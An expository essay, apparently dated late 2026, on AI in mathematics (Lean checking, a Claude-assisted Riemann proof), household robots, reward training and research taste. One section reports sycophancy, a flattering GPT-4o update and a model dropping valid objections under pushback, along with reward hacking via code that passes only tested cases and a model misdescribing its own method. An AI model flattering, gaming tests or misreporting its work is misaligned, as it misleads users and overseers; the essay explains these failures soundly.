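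To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you start with the numbers 2m and 2n, and your goal is to find a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. A good move is to choose m + n as k. The goal becomes 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and a standard algebra move finishes the proof. If you choose m + n + 1 instead, the new goal is false and no legal moves can prove it.

A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the finished proof against fixed rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, point out that this suits AI-written proofs, because only the kernel has to be trustworthy. The kernel will reject invalid proofs, however often a language model makes things up.

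Hindustan Times says that using a kernel to check a language model's work isn't circular, because the model is statistical and the kernel follows exact rules. The kernel could still have a bug, so programmers have written several independent ones in different languages. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug, and programmers know to look for it.

The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), for example, 2 − 3 is 0 because there are no negative numbers. Someone who forgets this could write a claim that is false in ordinary mathematics and get a valid proof of it. People therefore still have to read the statement, though they can skip the proof.

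Until recently, the main drawback of formalising proofs was the labour. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that putting a one-page textbook proof into Lean takes days or weeks, even when all the definitions are ready. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of the formal proof's length to that of the human one, according to Computational Complexity (2026). AI systems have since taken over much of the work of formalisation. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, reports that they have formalised all of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

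### Lean as a teacher

A checker can also help train the systems whose work it checks. AlphaZero learned from the result of each game, and a program that writes proofs in Lean can learn in much the same way from whether the kernel accepts each proof. The model tries to prove many statements, and training makes the steps in accepted proofs more likely. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

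A model trained this way gets no reward and learns nothing if it fails at every attempt, so its builders have to supply easier statements to prove first. They also need examples to start from. Volunteers had unknowingly been preparing these for years in Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Mathlib has had a critical role in training AI for mathematical reasoning, according to *CSLib* (2026).

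It's unclear how much of this training went into the unreleased models behind the results of 2026. But proofs that people don't want to read are a predictable side effect of the method. The kernel accepts any valid proof, however ugly, so a model trained only on the kernel's output isn't rewarded for making proofs readable.

### From set questions to open problems

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath test for the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4, its hardest part, came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two sets differ a little because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can't explain so large a rise.

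FrontierMath has answers that somebody already knows, and a system can sometimes reach the right one without being able to prove it. Open problems test more. These are the main results that AI companies or their employees announced in 2026, with how they stood at the start of December:

| Date | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Pagel counts it as solved |
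| 8 September | OpenAI claims a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Still a claim, with some scepticism |
| 6 October | OpenAI publishes 722 manuscripts | Just under half have Lean proofs |
| November | Buckmaster and Alpöge claim a stronger Navier–Stokes result | Still a claim |
| 20 November | Alpöge announces a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify it |

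The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a unit-spaced three-by-three grid, for instance, give 12 such pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of such pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Mathematicians expected him to be right, but the model found a counterexample.

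The disproof bears on Felin and Holweg's argument that AI follows existing data while people can believe things that the data contradicts. Nearly everything written about the conjecture suggested it was true, yet the model disproved it. The model may have done so without believing anything. A mathematician needs a lot of conviction to spend five years trying to refute something that colleagues think is true, because that time can't be recovered. A company doesn't need that conviction to use a small part of its computing on the unlikely answer.

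The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid motion allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speeds. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on OpenAI's solution for 88 hours, which cost an estimated $10 million or more. Some mathematicians coordinated the process but did not contribute as experts on the subject.

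Other mathematicians were sceptical. Some said that OpenAI had relied more on earlier researchers' work than it acknowledged, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, which summarises a BBC report. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, then claimed in November that the equations can break down with no outside force driving the fluid. Pagel considers their result, if it holds, stronger than OpenAI's.

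She also counted how many famous problems on Wikipedia's list mathematicians had solved each year. From 2015 to 2025 they solved about three a year, none with AI. In 2026 there were 13 claimed solutions, all involving AI. The list is a rough guide and some of the claims may fail, but 2026 would still be unusual unless several did.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The best-known claim, and the one with the most thorough checking, concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, so it is off by 130. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected such errors with what is now called the zeta function, which starts from the sum

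ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

Here s can be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and Riemann extended the function to values of s for which the sum has no finite answer. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, which mathematicians regard as trivial, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022). The Riemann Hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If it is true, the error in the estimated number of primes up to a given number never grows much faster than that number's square root.

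Computers had confirmed this for the first 12 trillion zeros. That is strong evidence but no proof, because there are infinitely many more.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. The code fills 175,187 files and contains some 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments.

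The note also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge had decided not to publish. Newspapers repeated the figure, but on 23 November he said it was a joke he hadn't expected anyone to take literally. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his description of the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

#### Who did what

Alpöge started from an older proof of a similar statement, which used Sergei Stepanov's method. The method limits how many solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100, for example, has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, the equation has at most ten solutions.

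But whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note at length. In these extracts, Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler "toy" problem and that he guided the work to the right setting. This led to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift stands in for one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge calls this one of tens of ideas from Claude that amazed him, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

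The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. His timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI had announced, so another company's AI also contributed to the start of the work. He admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the mathematics.

Anthropic, which sells Claude, had listed its shares on the stock market the day before the announcement. Alpöge addressed the timing in his note and rejected the cynical reading of it. The company's interest doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, since anyone can run the checks, but it matters for the account of who did what, which relies almost entirely on Alpöge's word. He also used a version of Claude that the public doesn't have, so outsiders can't repeat the work to see how much human guidance it needs.

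#### What the checks covered

Within a day, volunteers had compiled the files and run them through several checkers. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" (quoted in Mint, 2026). The two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed it.

The first step was to check that Alpöge had proved the right statement, since he could have written it down incorrectly, or Claude could have written an easier statement that looked the same. The final theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that definition more than a year before the proof existed, so it was not written to suit the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the intended statement, and people also read the definitions.

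The volunteers also looked for hidden assumptions. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add new axioms. The volunteers found neither, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's own checker and four independent kernels then accepted every file. Two of those kernels have been formally proved unable to accept an invalid proof.

As of 22 November, a few of the longest runs hadn't finished. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, was waiting for one of them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo independently repeated the main checks and found no errors. The proof also covers a version of the hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the much wider family to which mathematicians sometimes apply the same name.

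Another attempt at the hypothesis is a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who says it is far from ready and has problems. It is much shorter than Alpöge's code, but it has no formal version, so experts have to judge it line by line, which could take years.

#### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, written with Claude. One had about 300,000 lines and was meant to be easier to read, and the other had about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both prove the same results as the original, and that Rubinstein had finished checking the shorter one a day later. More than 99% of the original's lines had been unnecessary, so its length showed very little about how deep the argument was.

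Rubinstein is also writing an explanation for people, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His second draft has 265 pages and leaves several intermediate results unproved. It sets out the argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but must also be small. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,024 and 1,024 can only be 0. Two longer write-ups, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, follow the formal proof step by step. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody has yet reviewed either one fully and independently.

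To award the prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires that the solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass after that, and that mathematicians generally accept it. In early December, no journal had published a full human-readable account. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge was eligible and that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", as International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

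### Insight, or knowledge and computing power?

Balázs had framed the dispute in an essay he submitted on 24 September, eight weeks before the announcement. He wrote that machines have colossal knowledge and computing power, while people have limited amounts of both but also a sense of beauty and elegance. He did not think the machines' advantages could beat human intuition in all of mathematics, "at least for many years to come". He argued that without a sense of beauty and elegance, it is very hard to find a way through all the theorems that somebody might prove.

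One theorem can't refute a claim about all of mathematics, but this one casts doubt on his reason for the claim, because a search for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is about as hard to navigate as any in the subject. Either Claude has something that serves the same purpose as a mathematician's taste, or such a search doesn't require taste.

Pagel denies that such problems can be solved by brute force. If "brute force" means trying possibilities without judgment, she must be right, given the 74-digit number of possibilities for even a short proof. A system that succeeds has to favour promising steps over the rest. But this doesn't refute Balázs's claim that machines search and combine what people already know, because that can also involve plenty of judgment. Pagel leaves open whether such a system reasons exactly as a mathematician does.

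The best evidence for insight is the chain of √X lifts. After describing the suggestion, Alpöge adds, "what else could it be?" Mathematicians often react this way to an idea that surprises them at first but seems natural once they have seen it. If Simon was right that intuition is learned recognition, then a model that has learned most of number theory and proposes the right length for the chain can fairly be said to have intuition.

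The proof is also a problem for Dreyfus's argument about relevance, because it draws on results from all over number theory and nobody gave Claude a list of the relevant ones. Dreyfus could answer that mathematicians write down nearly everything that could be relevant to a proof, while much of what could matter in a kitchen or at a racecourse isn't written down.

The best evidence against machine intuition is the length of the output, which ran to 17 million lines when 76,000 would do. Nobody with a mathematician's taste would submit that. But a sense of what will work is different from care in writing it up, and many mathematicians keep messy notebooks. Claude also helped shorten the output.

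Nobody has traced how Claude arrived at its suggestions. Asking it might not help, because an earlier Claude model said it had added numbers by carrying the 1 when it had used a different method.

Leading mathematicians had expected the problem to need something new. In a remark quoted in kwnorton's *The Absurd Mathematician*, the Fields medallist James Maynard said of the Riemann Hypothesis: "It's going to need some big idea from somewhere else." Mowshowitz reproduces a list of predictions in which Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, says 35 days before the announcement that it needs "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". (The quotation is second-hand and has a gap in it, so he may have hedged more than it suggests.)

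Maynard may have been right about the idea. Rubinstein's outline connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, which is at least surprising. Like most forecasters, both men seem to have misjudged how soon someone would have the idea.

Steven Strogatz of Cornell University described Alpöge and Claude as "A very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", in a remark collected in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. That description fits Alpöge's account of the early weeks well, but it fits the end less well, because by then, according to him, Claude was choosing the direction of the work.

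### A proof that nobody can explain

Most of the criticism from mathematicians concerns what the proof leaves out. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the object of mathematics is "the question 'why?'" and that this proof doesn't answer it at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. According to International Business Times Australia, Maynard was "super excited" about the solution but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had produced it.

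The mutilated chessboard problem is a small example of the difference between proving a result and explaining it. Trying every arrangement of the dominoes proves that none of them covers the board. The colouring argument proves this too, but it also explains why and helps predict what will happen on other boards.

Mathematicians have argued about computer-assisted proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Appel and Haken showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of these could occur in a smallest counterexample. Many mathematicians disliked a proof that no person could check by hand.

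But the division of labour was nearly the opposite. Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and could explain it to anyone, and the computer did the tedious part. Alpöge couldn't explain all of his proof when he released it, because the machine had supplied much of the strategy too. The newer proof was easier to trust from the start. Readers in 1976 had to rely on a program written for that one proof, and Georges Gonthier didn't verify the whole argument with a general-purpose proof checker until 2005. The Riemann proof had passed several such checkers within two days.

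Later mathematicians cut the number of arrangements in the older proof to 633, but after fifty years there is still no accepted proof that a person could comfortably check by hand. The theorem may have no short explanation. The Riemann proof looks more promising, since it is already more than 99% shorter than it was at first and its central idea fits in a sentence.

Eugenia Cheng argues that what Claude did isn't mathematics at all. In an article quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. The comparison fits the process, since as far as anyone knows, Claude didn't do what mathematicians train for years to do. It fits the result less well. A helicopter leaves no path for climbers, but a formal proof contains every step of the argument, and people are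 now working to make it easier to follow.

Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London says in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, and that people who understand it may be able to build new mathematics on it. Until now, mathematicians have built on proofs by understanding them, but that may change. On 29 November the AI company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof's method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check found that the new code compiles and openly assumes three outside theorems, though nobody had yet confirmed that it states those theorems correctly. If the extension holds up, Axiom Math will have built on the proof with a machine's help before anyone could explain the whole of the original.

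## Manual work and judgment that cannot be checked

A game of Go has a winner, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. A Kiva warehouse has a flat floor and racks that a robot can lift. In each case people could easily score the result or control the surroundings, and machines did well, often by methods unlike people's. This suggests the hypothesis that recasting a problem for machines works when at least one of those conditions holds and is much harder when neither does.

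Unlike the label "routinisable", this hypothesis could be proved wrong, because anyone can look for the two conditions before a machine has succeeded. Housework is a good test, since no two homes are alike. Another is deciding whether a research question is worth a year's work, since there is no agreed way to score the decision.

### Moravec's paradox

Building a machine that plays draughts as well as an adult is easier than building one that perceives and moves as well as a one-year-old. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, still holds for much manual work.

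One explanation is evolution. Animals have moved and grasped things for hundreds of millions of years, while people have done mathematics for only a few thousand. Natural selection has had time to make people good at the older skills, so nearly everyone is about equally good at them, while ability at the newer ones varies far more. Schaal therefore counts a task as easier to automate if people vary a lot in how well they do it.

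Evolution is a better explanation of why people are good at grasping objects than of why machines are bad at it. Birds had been evolving for well over 100 million years when the Wright brothers flew, yet within a few decades aircraft were faster than any bird. Low variation may also just mean that a task is easy, like pressing a doorbell.

Another explanation is a lack of data. People have written trillions of words but have rarely recorded what their hands do in a form a robot could use.

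Robots also can't make up for this by practising as game programs do, because physical trials are slow. Somebody has to put the cups back after each attempt, and attempts can go badly wrong. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled real robots, and unsafe movements damaged equipment.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, used up to 30 full-time operators to complete about 14,000 robot runs in 41 days. AlphaGo's position-judging network learned from about 30 million games. At the operators' pace, 30 million robot runs would take more than 200 years. So although housework is easy to score by looking at the result, collecting enough scores takes a lot of time and labor.

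If a lack of data and trials is the main obstacle, the paradox should weaken as companies collect more recordings and build better simulators. The evolutionary explanation gives less reason to expect that.

### How a robot learns a chore

The model π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, illustrates the usual method. A person steers a robot through a chore by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction. A network is then trained to predict the person's next movements. In the first stage, software turns the movements into symbols, and the network learns to predict them one after another by the same procedure that trains a language model.

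*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and captioned pictures from the web. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the trained network first generates a smaller step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces the movements for it.

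This is close to the tacit-rules account, since nobody tells the robot how to hold a pillow. But the robot works from pictures and positions and has no sense of touch, so it would miss much of Cook Ding's skill.

Black and colleagues also tested whether training in more places helps. They trained versions of the model on recordings from between 3 and 104 places, keeping the number of examples the same, and tested them in mock homes that none of them had trained on. Performance generally rose with the number of places, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a model trained on the test homes themselves. For these chores, a robot may not need to train in a particular home if it has trained in enough different ones.

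Simulation offers a cheaper source of variety. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes 2,500 simulated kitchens, with over 600 hours of human demonstrations and another 1,600 hours generated by software. A computer can reset a simulated kitchen instantly, which makes housework a little more like a game. But a simulator may get wrong how real cups slip and dent, and robots can have trouble with change even in simulation. In *X2Real* (2026), one model's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when the simulated conditions no longer resembled its training.

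### Success rates in unfamiliar places

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were new to it, on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink, and reported that it consistently succeeded. But they work for the company that makes the model, they chose the jobs, and they scored it by the share of steps it completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a much harsher test. At 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, an operator made up a task from whatever objects were around. Two systems then tried it in turn, and the operator didn't know which was which. *RoboArena* (2025) describes earlier blind comparisons of this kind, made with one type of robot at seven academic institutions.

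None of the eight systems succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, from picking things up to using tools. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on the easiest tasks and 0.4% on the hardest. MolmoAct2, which some of the researchers had built, did best of the five specialised robot models, but it succeeded only 6% to 13% of the time.

The researchers then gave the five robot models 100 demonstrations of each task in a fixed set, recorded on the same robot in the place where it would be tested. The best model now succeeded in 82% of trials on a cheap arm, 84% on a research arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, since the main change was the familiar surroundings. But the tasks had also changed, and the fixed ones may have been easier.

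The fourth robot was a humanoid that had to walk as well as handle things. It got the same number of demonstrations for jobs such as folding a towel and hanging up keys, but every model failed in every trial, although the surroundings were familiar. *LocoManiLab* (2026), from another group, reports better results on a different set of humanoid tasks. One model succeeded 80.2% of the time on tasks it had trained on, but only 25.2% on new ones.

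Some failures look like a lack of common sense. No robot model scored above 30% on any task in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), and none succeeded when it had to remember an object that had gone out of sight. Babies usually start looking for hidden toys before their first birthday. The suggested cause is that all the models trained on the same recordings, which contain few such situations.

### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

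General-purpose language models did surprisingly well against a specialised robot model in Nguyen and colleagues' test, given that nobody had trained them on demonstrations of the tasks. In 901 direct comparisons, they got further than the robot model 394 times and less far 265 times, and the rest were ties.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose where a robot's hands should go next, and ordinary software worked out how to move them there. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, compared with 19.3% for the best of 40 robot models. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% with the same setup. The comparison with the robot models isn't quite even, because Astra got a written description of each task and they did not.

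Astra's average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 5% |
| Sort objects by a written description | 30% | 1% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |

Astra was far better at tasks that depend on working out what to do, and far worse at tasks that depend on skilled movement. In one trial it knocked over its own tower while reaching for the next block. It seems to have learned from text what a tower is, but not how to move an arm around one.

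Machines may be able to do some of these tasks by a different method. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes robots controlled by programs that get the distance to each point in view as well as its colour. After a round of improvement, the programs stacked bowls in 86% of simulated trials, up from none, and succeeded at pouring every time. If they don't pour as a person does, this is a case of recasting. But their success rate at making toast stayed at 29%, and they never put away a laptop and headphones successfully.

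### Company demonstrations

The most impressive results from robots in homes come from companies. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, says its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these results are the company's own and have not been peer reviewed.

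Figure counted only completed tasks, which is stricter than counting individual steps, but the robots had practised these three chores elsewhere. Even if the reported success rate is right, a robot that had to do all three in a row would finish about 18% of the time, assuming its failures were independent.

Staged demonstrations are even weaker evidence. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot that served bread and microwaved chicken in under eight minutes. The robot did this in a model apartment, and a single success does not show how often it fails.

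Companies' commercial plans fit the hypothesis better than their videos do. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that an earlier Figure robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW factory, where the carmaker had added barriers and partitions. The company 1X offers remote supervision by a human expert when its $20,000 home robot has to do an unfamiliar or complicated chore.

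Pessimistic headlines also need careful reading. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* says that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, citing Stanford University's AI Index. That figure is based on a best score of 12.4% on a set of 1,000 simulated chores, not on tests of robots in people's homes.

### Training to be right and training to please

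Anyone can see whether a robot has made a bed, but judging whether a research question was worth asking is much harder and may take decades.

This affects how developers can train a system. On a checkable task, a program compares the answer with a known one, runs tests on the code or passes the proof to a checker, and the model gets a reward if it is right. Where no such check exists, developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices:

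P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Developers then train the main model to produce answers that score highly.

Suppose a model reviews designs for a footbridge. An honest review warns that a joint may crack, and a flattering one praises the design. The raters can't test the joint, and 70% of them prefer the flattering review. The reward model will score the flattering review about 0.85 higher, so training will make such reviews more common. If engineers loaded the joint until it broke and rewarded accurate warnings, training would favour the honest review.

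In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. The company later said that one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Checkable rewards can go wrong too. If the tests for a program cover only ten cases, a model can get full marks for code that handles only those ten. Somebody can expose the flaw by adding an eleventh case, but asking more people about the footbridge would repeat the same mistake and make us more confident in it.

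### Two papers and two rejections

The best recent test of research judgment is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. For each question, the original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper.

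The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the paper on new data, the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

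The two agents' first ideas were fine and resembled the researchers' own, but the agents made poor decisions about what to do next. They dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half the money they had for the model.

The agents also handled criticism badly. Over about fifteen rounds, their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results, and the agents dropped several attractive claims that their experiments didn't support.

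Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when it was run on one of the questions. Stronger models have come out since. The result is good evidence that a model can be much better at engineering than at research judgment, but much weaker evidence about how long that gap will last.

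### Can a machine learn taste?

Many people expect the choice of problems to remain human work. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates argues that as proofs become easy to produce, the scarce skill will be knowing which results matter. A machine could produce endless correct proofs that nobody wants, showing that the square of a multiple of two is a multiple of four, that the square of a multiple of three is a multiple of nine, and so on.

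That shows why taste will be valuable, but not that machines can't have it. An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge on why AI will never have good taste argues that taste consists mostly of rejecting things and holding to the rejection under pressure. It says models give way because companies sell ones that please everyone. The author showed a draft to an AI model, which found five flaws and then withdrew all five when he argued back.

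Perhaps the objections were bad and the model was right to withdraw them. The essay also concedes that the barrier is commercial and that nothing intrinsic to AI prevents it from having taste, so a company that wanted a stubborn critic could train one.

People's taste leaves records, such as citations, that a model can train on. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, with one paper cited much more than the other. They trained a model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it did about as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than any it had trained on.

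Kahneman and Klein thought that good intuition needs reliable cues and plenty of feedback. Researchers get little feedback on their choice of problems because each project takes years, but a model can use the feedback from everyone's projects. A person who judged one of those pairs every working day would need almost 3,000 years to get through them.

But citations measure popularity as well as merit, and it is easier to compare two finished papers than to think of a new one. Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose ideas, using the first as its judge. Other AI models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version. This is the footbridge problem again, since a model trained to score well with a judge may only have learned what that judge rates highly.

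*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates that AI-generated ideas would have 21.3% less impact than the papers people wrote to follow up the same work. The estimate is based on citations of similar papers, which correlate only weakly (0.155) with a given paper's own citations, so the exact gap means little.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what human research communities went on to do. The agents fell well short, and their proposals matched human papers far less often on the concrete approach than on the problem and the reasons for studying it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also started from sensible ideas but pursued them badly. If this pattern holds up, Yates may be wrong about where people's advantage lies. However, *IdeaTaste* counts a good approach as a miss if no human community has tried it.

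Records of outcomes have a similar gap. A bank learns whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them, and a laboratory that drops a project never learns what the project would have found. A machine trained on lending records can learn to tell which approved applicants will repay, but it can learn little about those who were turned away.

A shop can test a web page design by showing half its visitors one version and half another, then counting the sales. This makes the task checkable by using sales as the measure of good design, so a page that tricks people into buying could win.

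### How good is the human judge?

Matching human judgment is impressive only if that judgment is good. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

Those two figures fit together. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of the same 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250. Then each accepts 125 that the other rejects, which is half its list. Committees choosing at random would disagree on 375 papers, so κ, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is only 0.33. A machine that agreed with one committee on three-quarters of the papers would be as good a match as the other committee, and it could get there while having rather poor taste. (This kind of noise doesn't rescue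 the agents' papers, which both reviewers rejected with confidence.)

Judging people is no more reliable. A machine could have matched Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates by drawing lots.

In art there may be no common standard to match. The Algorithmic Bridge's essay notes that Tolstoy felt repulsion and tedium when he read *Hamlet*, and that Virginia Woolf despised *Ulysses*, which Vladimir Nabokov thought the greatest masterpiece of twentieth-century prose. A model trained on everyone's ratings would match none of these judgments. It might do better if trained on one person's ratings, as Goldberg's statistical models were trained on individual clinicians' judgments. Somebody could train a model on most of Nabokov's verdicts and test whether it predicted the rest, but its success wouldn't establish whether *Ulysses* is good.

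## What was forecast, what happened and what is forecast now

Forecasters have predicted some advances too early and others too late. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

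Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years after the chess forecast. The theorem forecast took nearly as long to come true, even if we generously count a program's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture. The program proved the theorem but didn't discover it, since mathematicians had posed the problem in the 1930s. Simon's deadline for machines to be able to do all human work passed in 1985, and robots still fail at most household jobs in unfamiliar rooms.

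Forecasts for Go erred the other way. Soon after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go, but it took 19. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired "maybe ten years", and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Both men overestimated the wait by a factor of about five, though Coulom was off by only eight years.

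Around 2020, people both overestimated and underestimated progress on self-driving cars. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla didn't open its first small service until 2025. Granger wrote in *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, a chapter that the OECD published in 2021, that every self-driving product still needed a human to take over when prompted, and that many experts thought anything better was a long way off. But by then Waymo had been carrying passengers near Phoenix without a driver for about a year.

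Granger also writes that by the late 1990s researchers thought they had nearly solved handwriting recognition, and reported hit rates such as 91.4%. Then websites began asking visitors to type distorted letters to show that they were human. People found this easy, but the programs did terribly, and it took 14 years for a published method to reliably beat many of the popular versions. So a machine that could read a cheque, Susskind's best counterexample to the economists, was still far from being able to read everything a person could.

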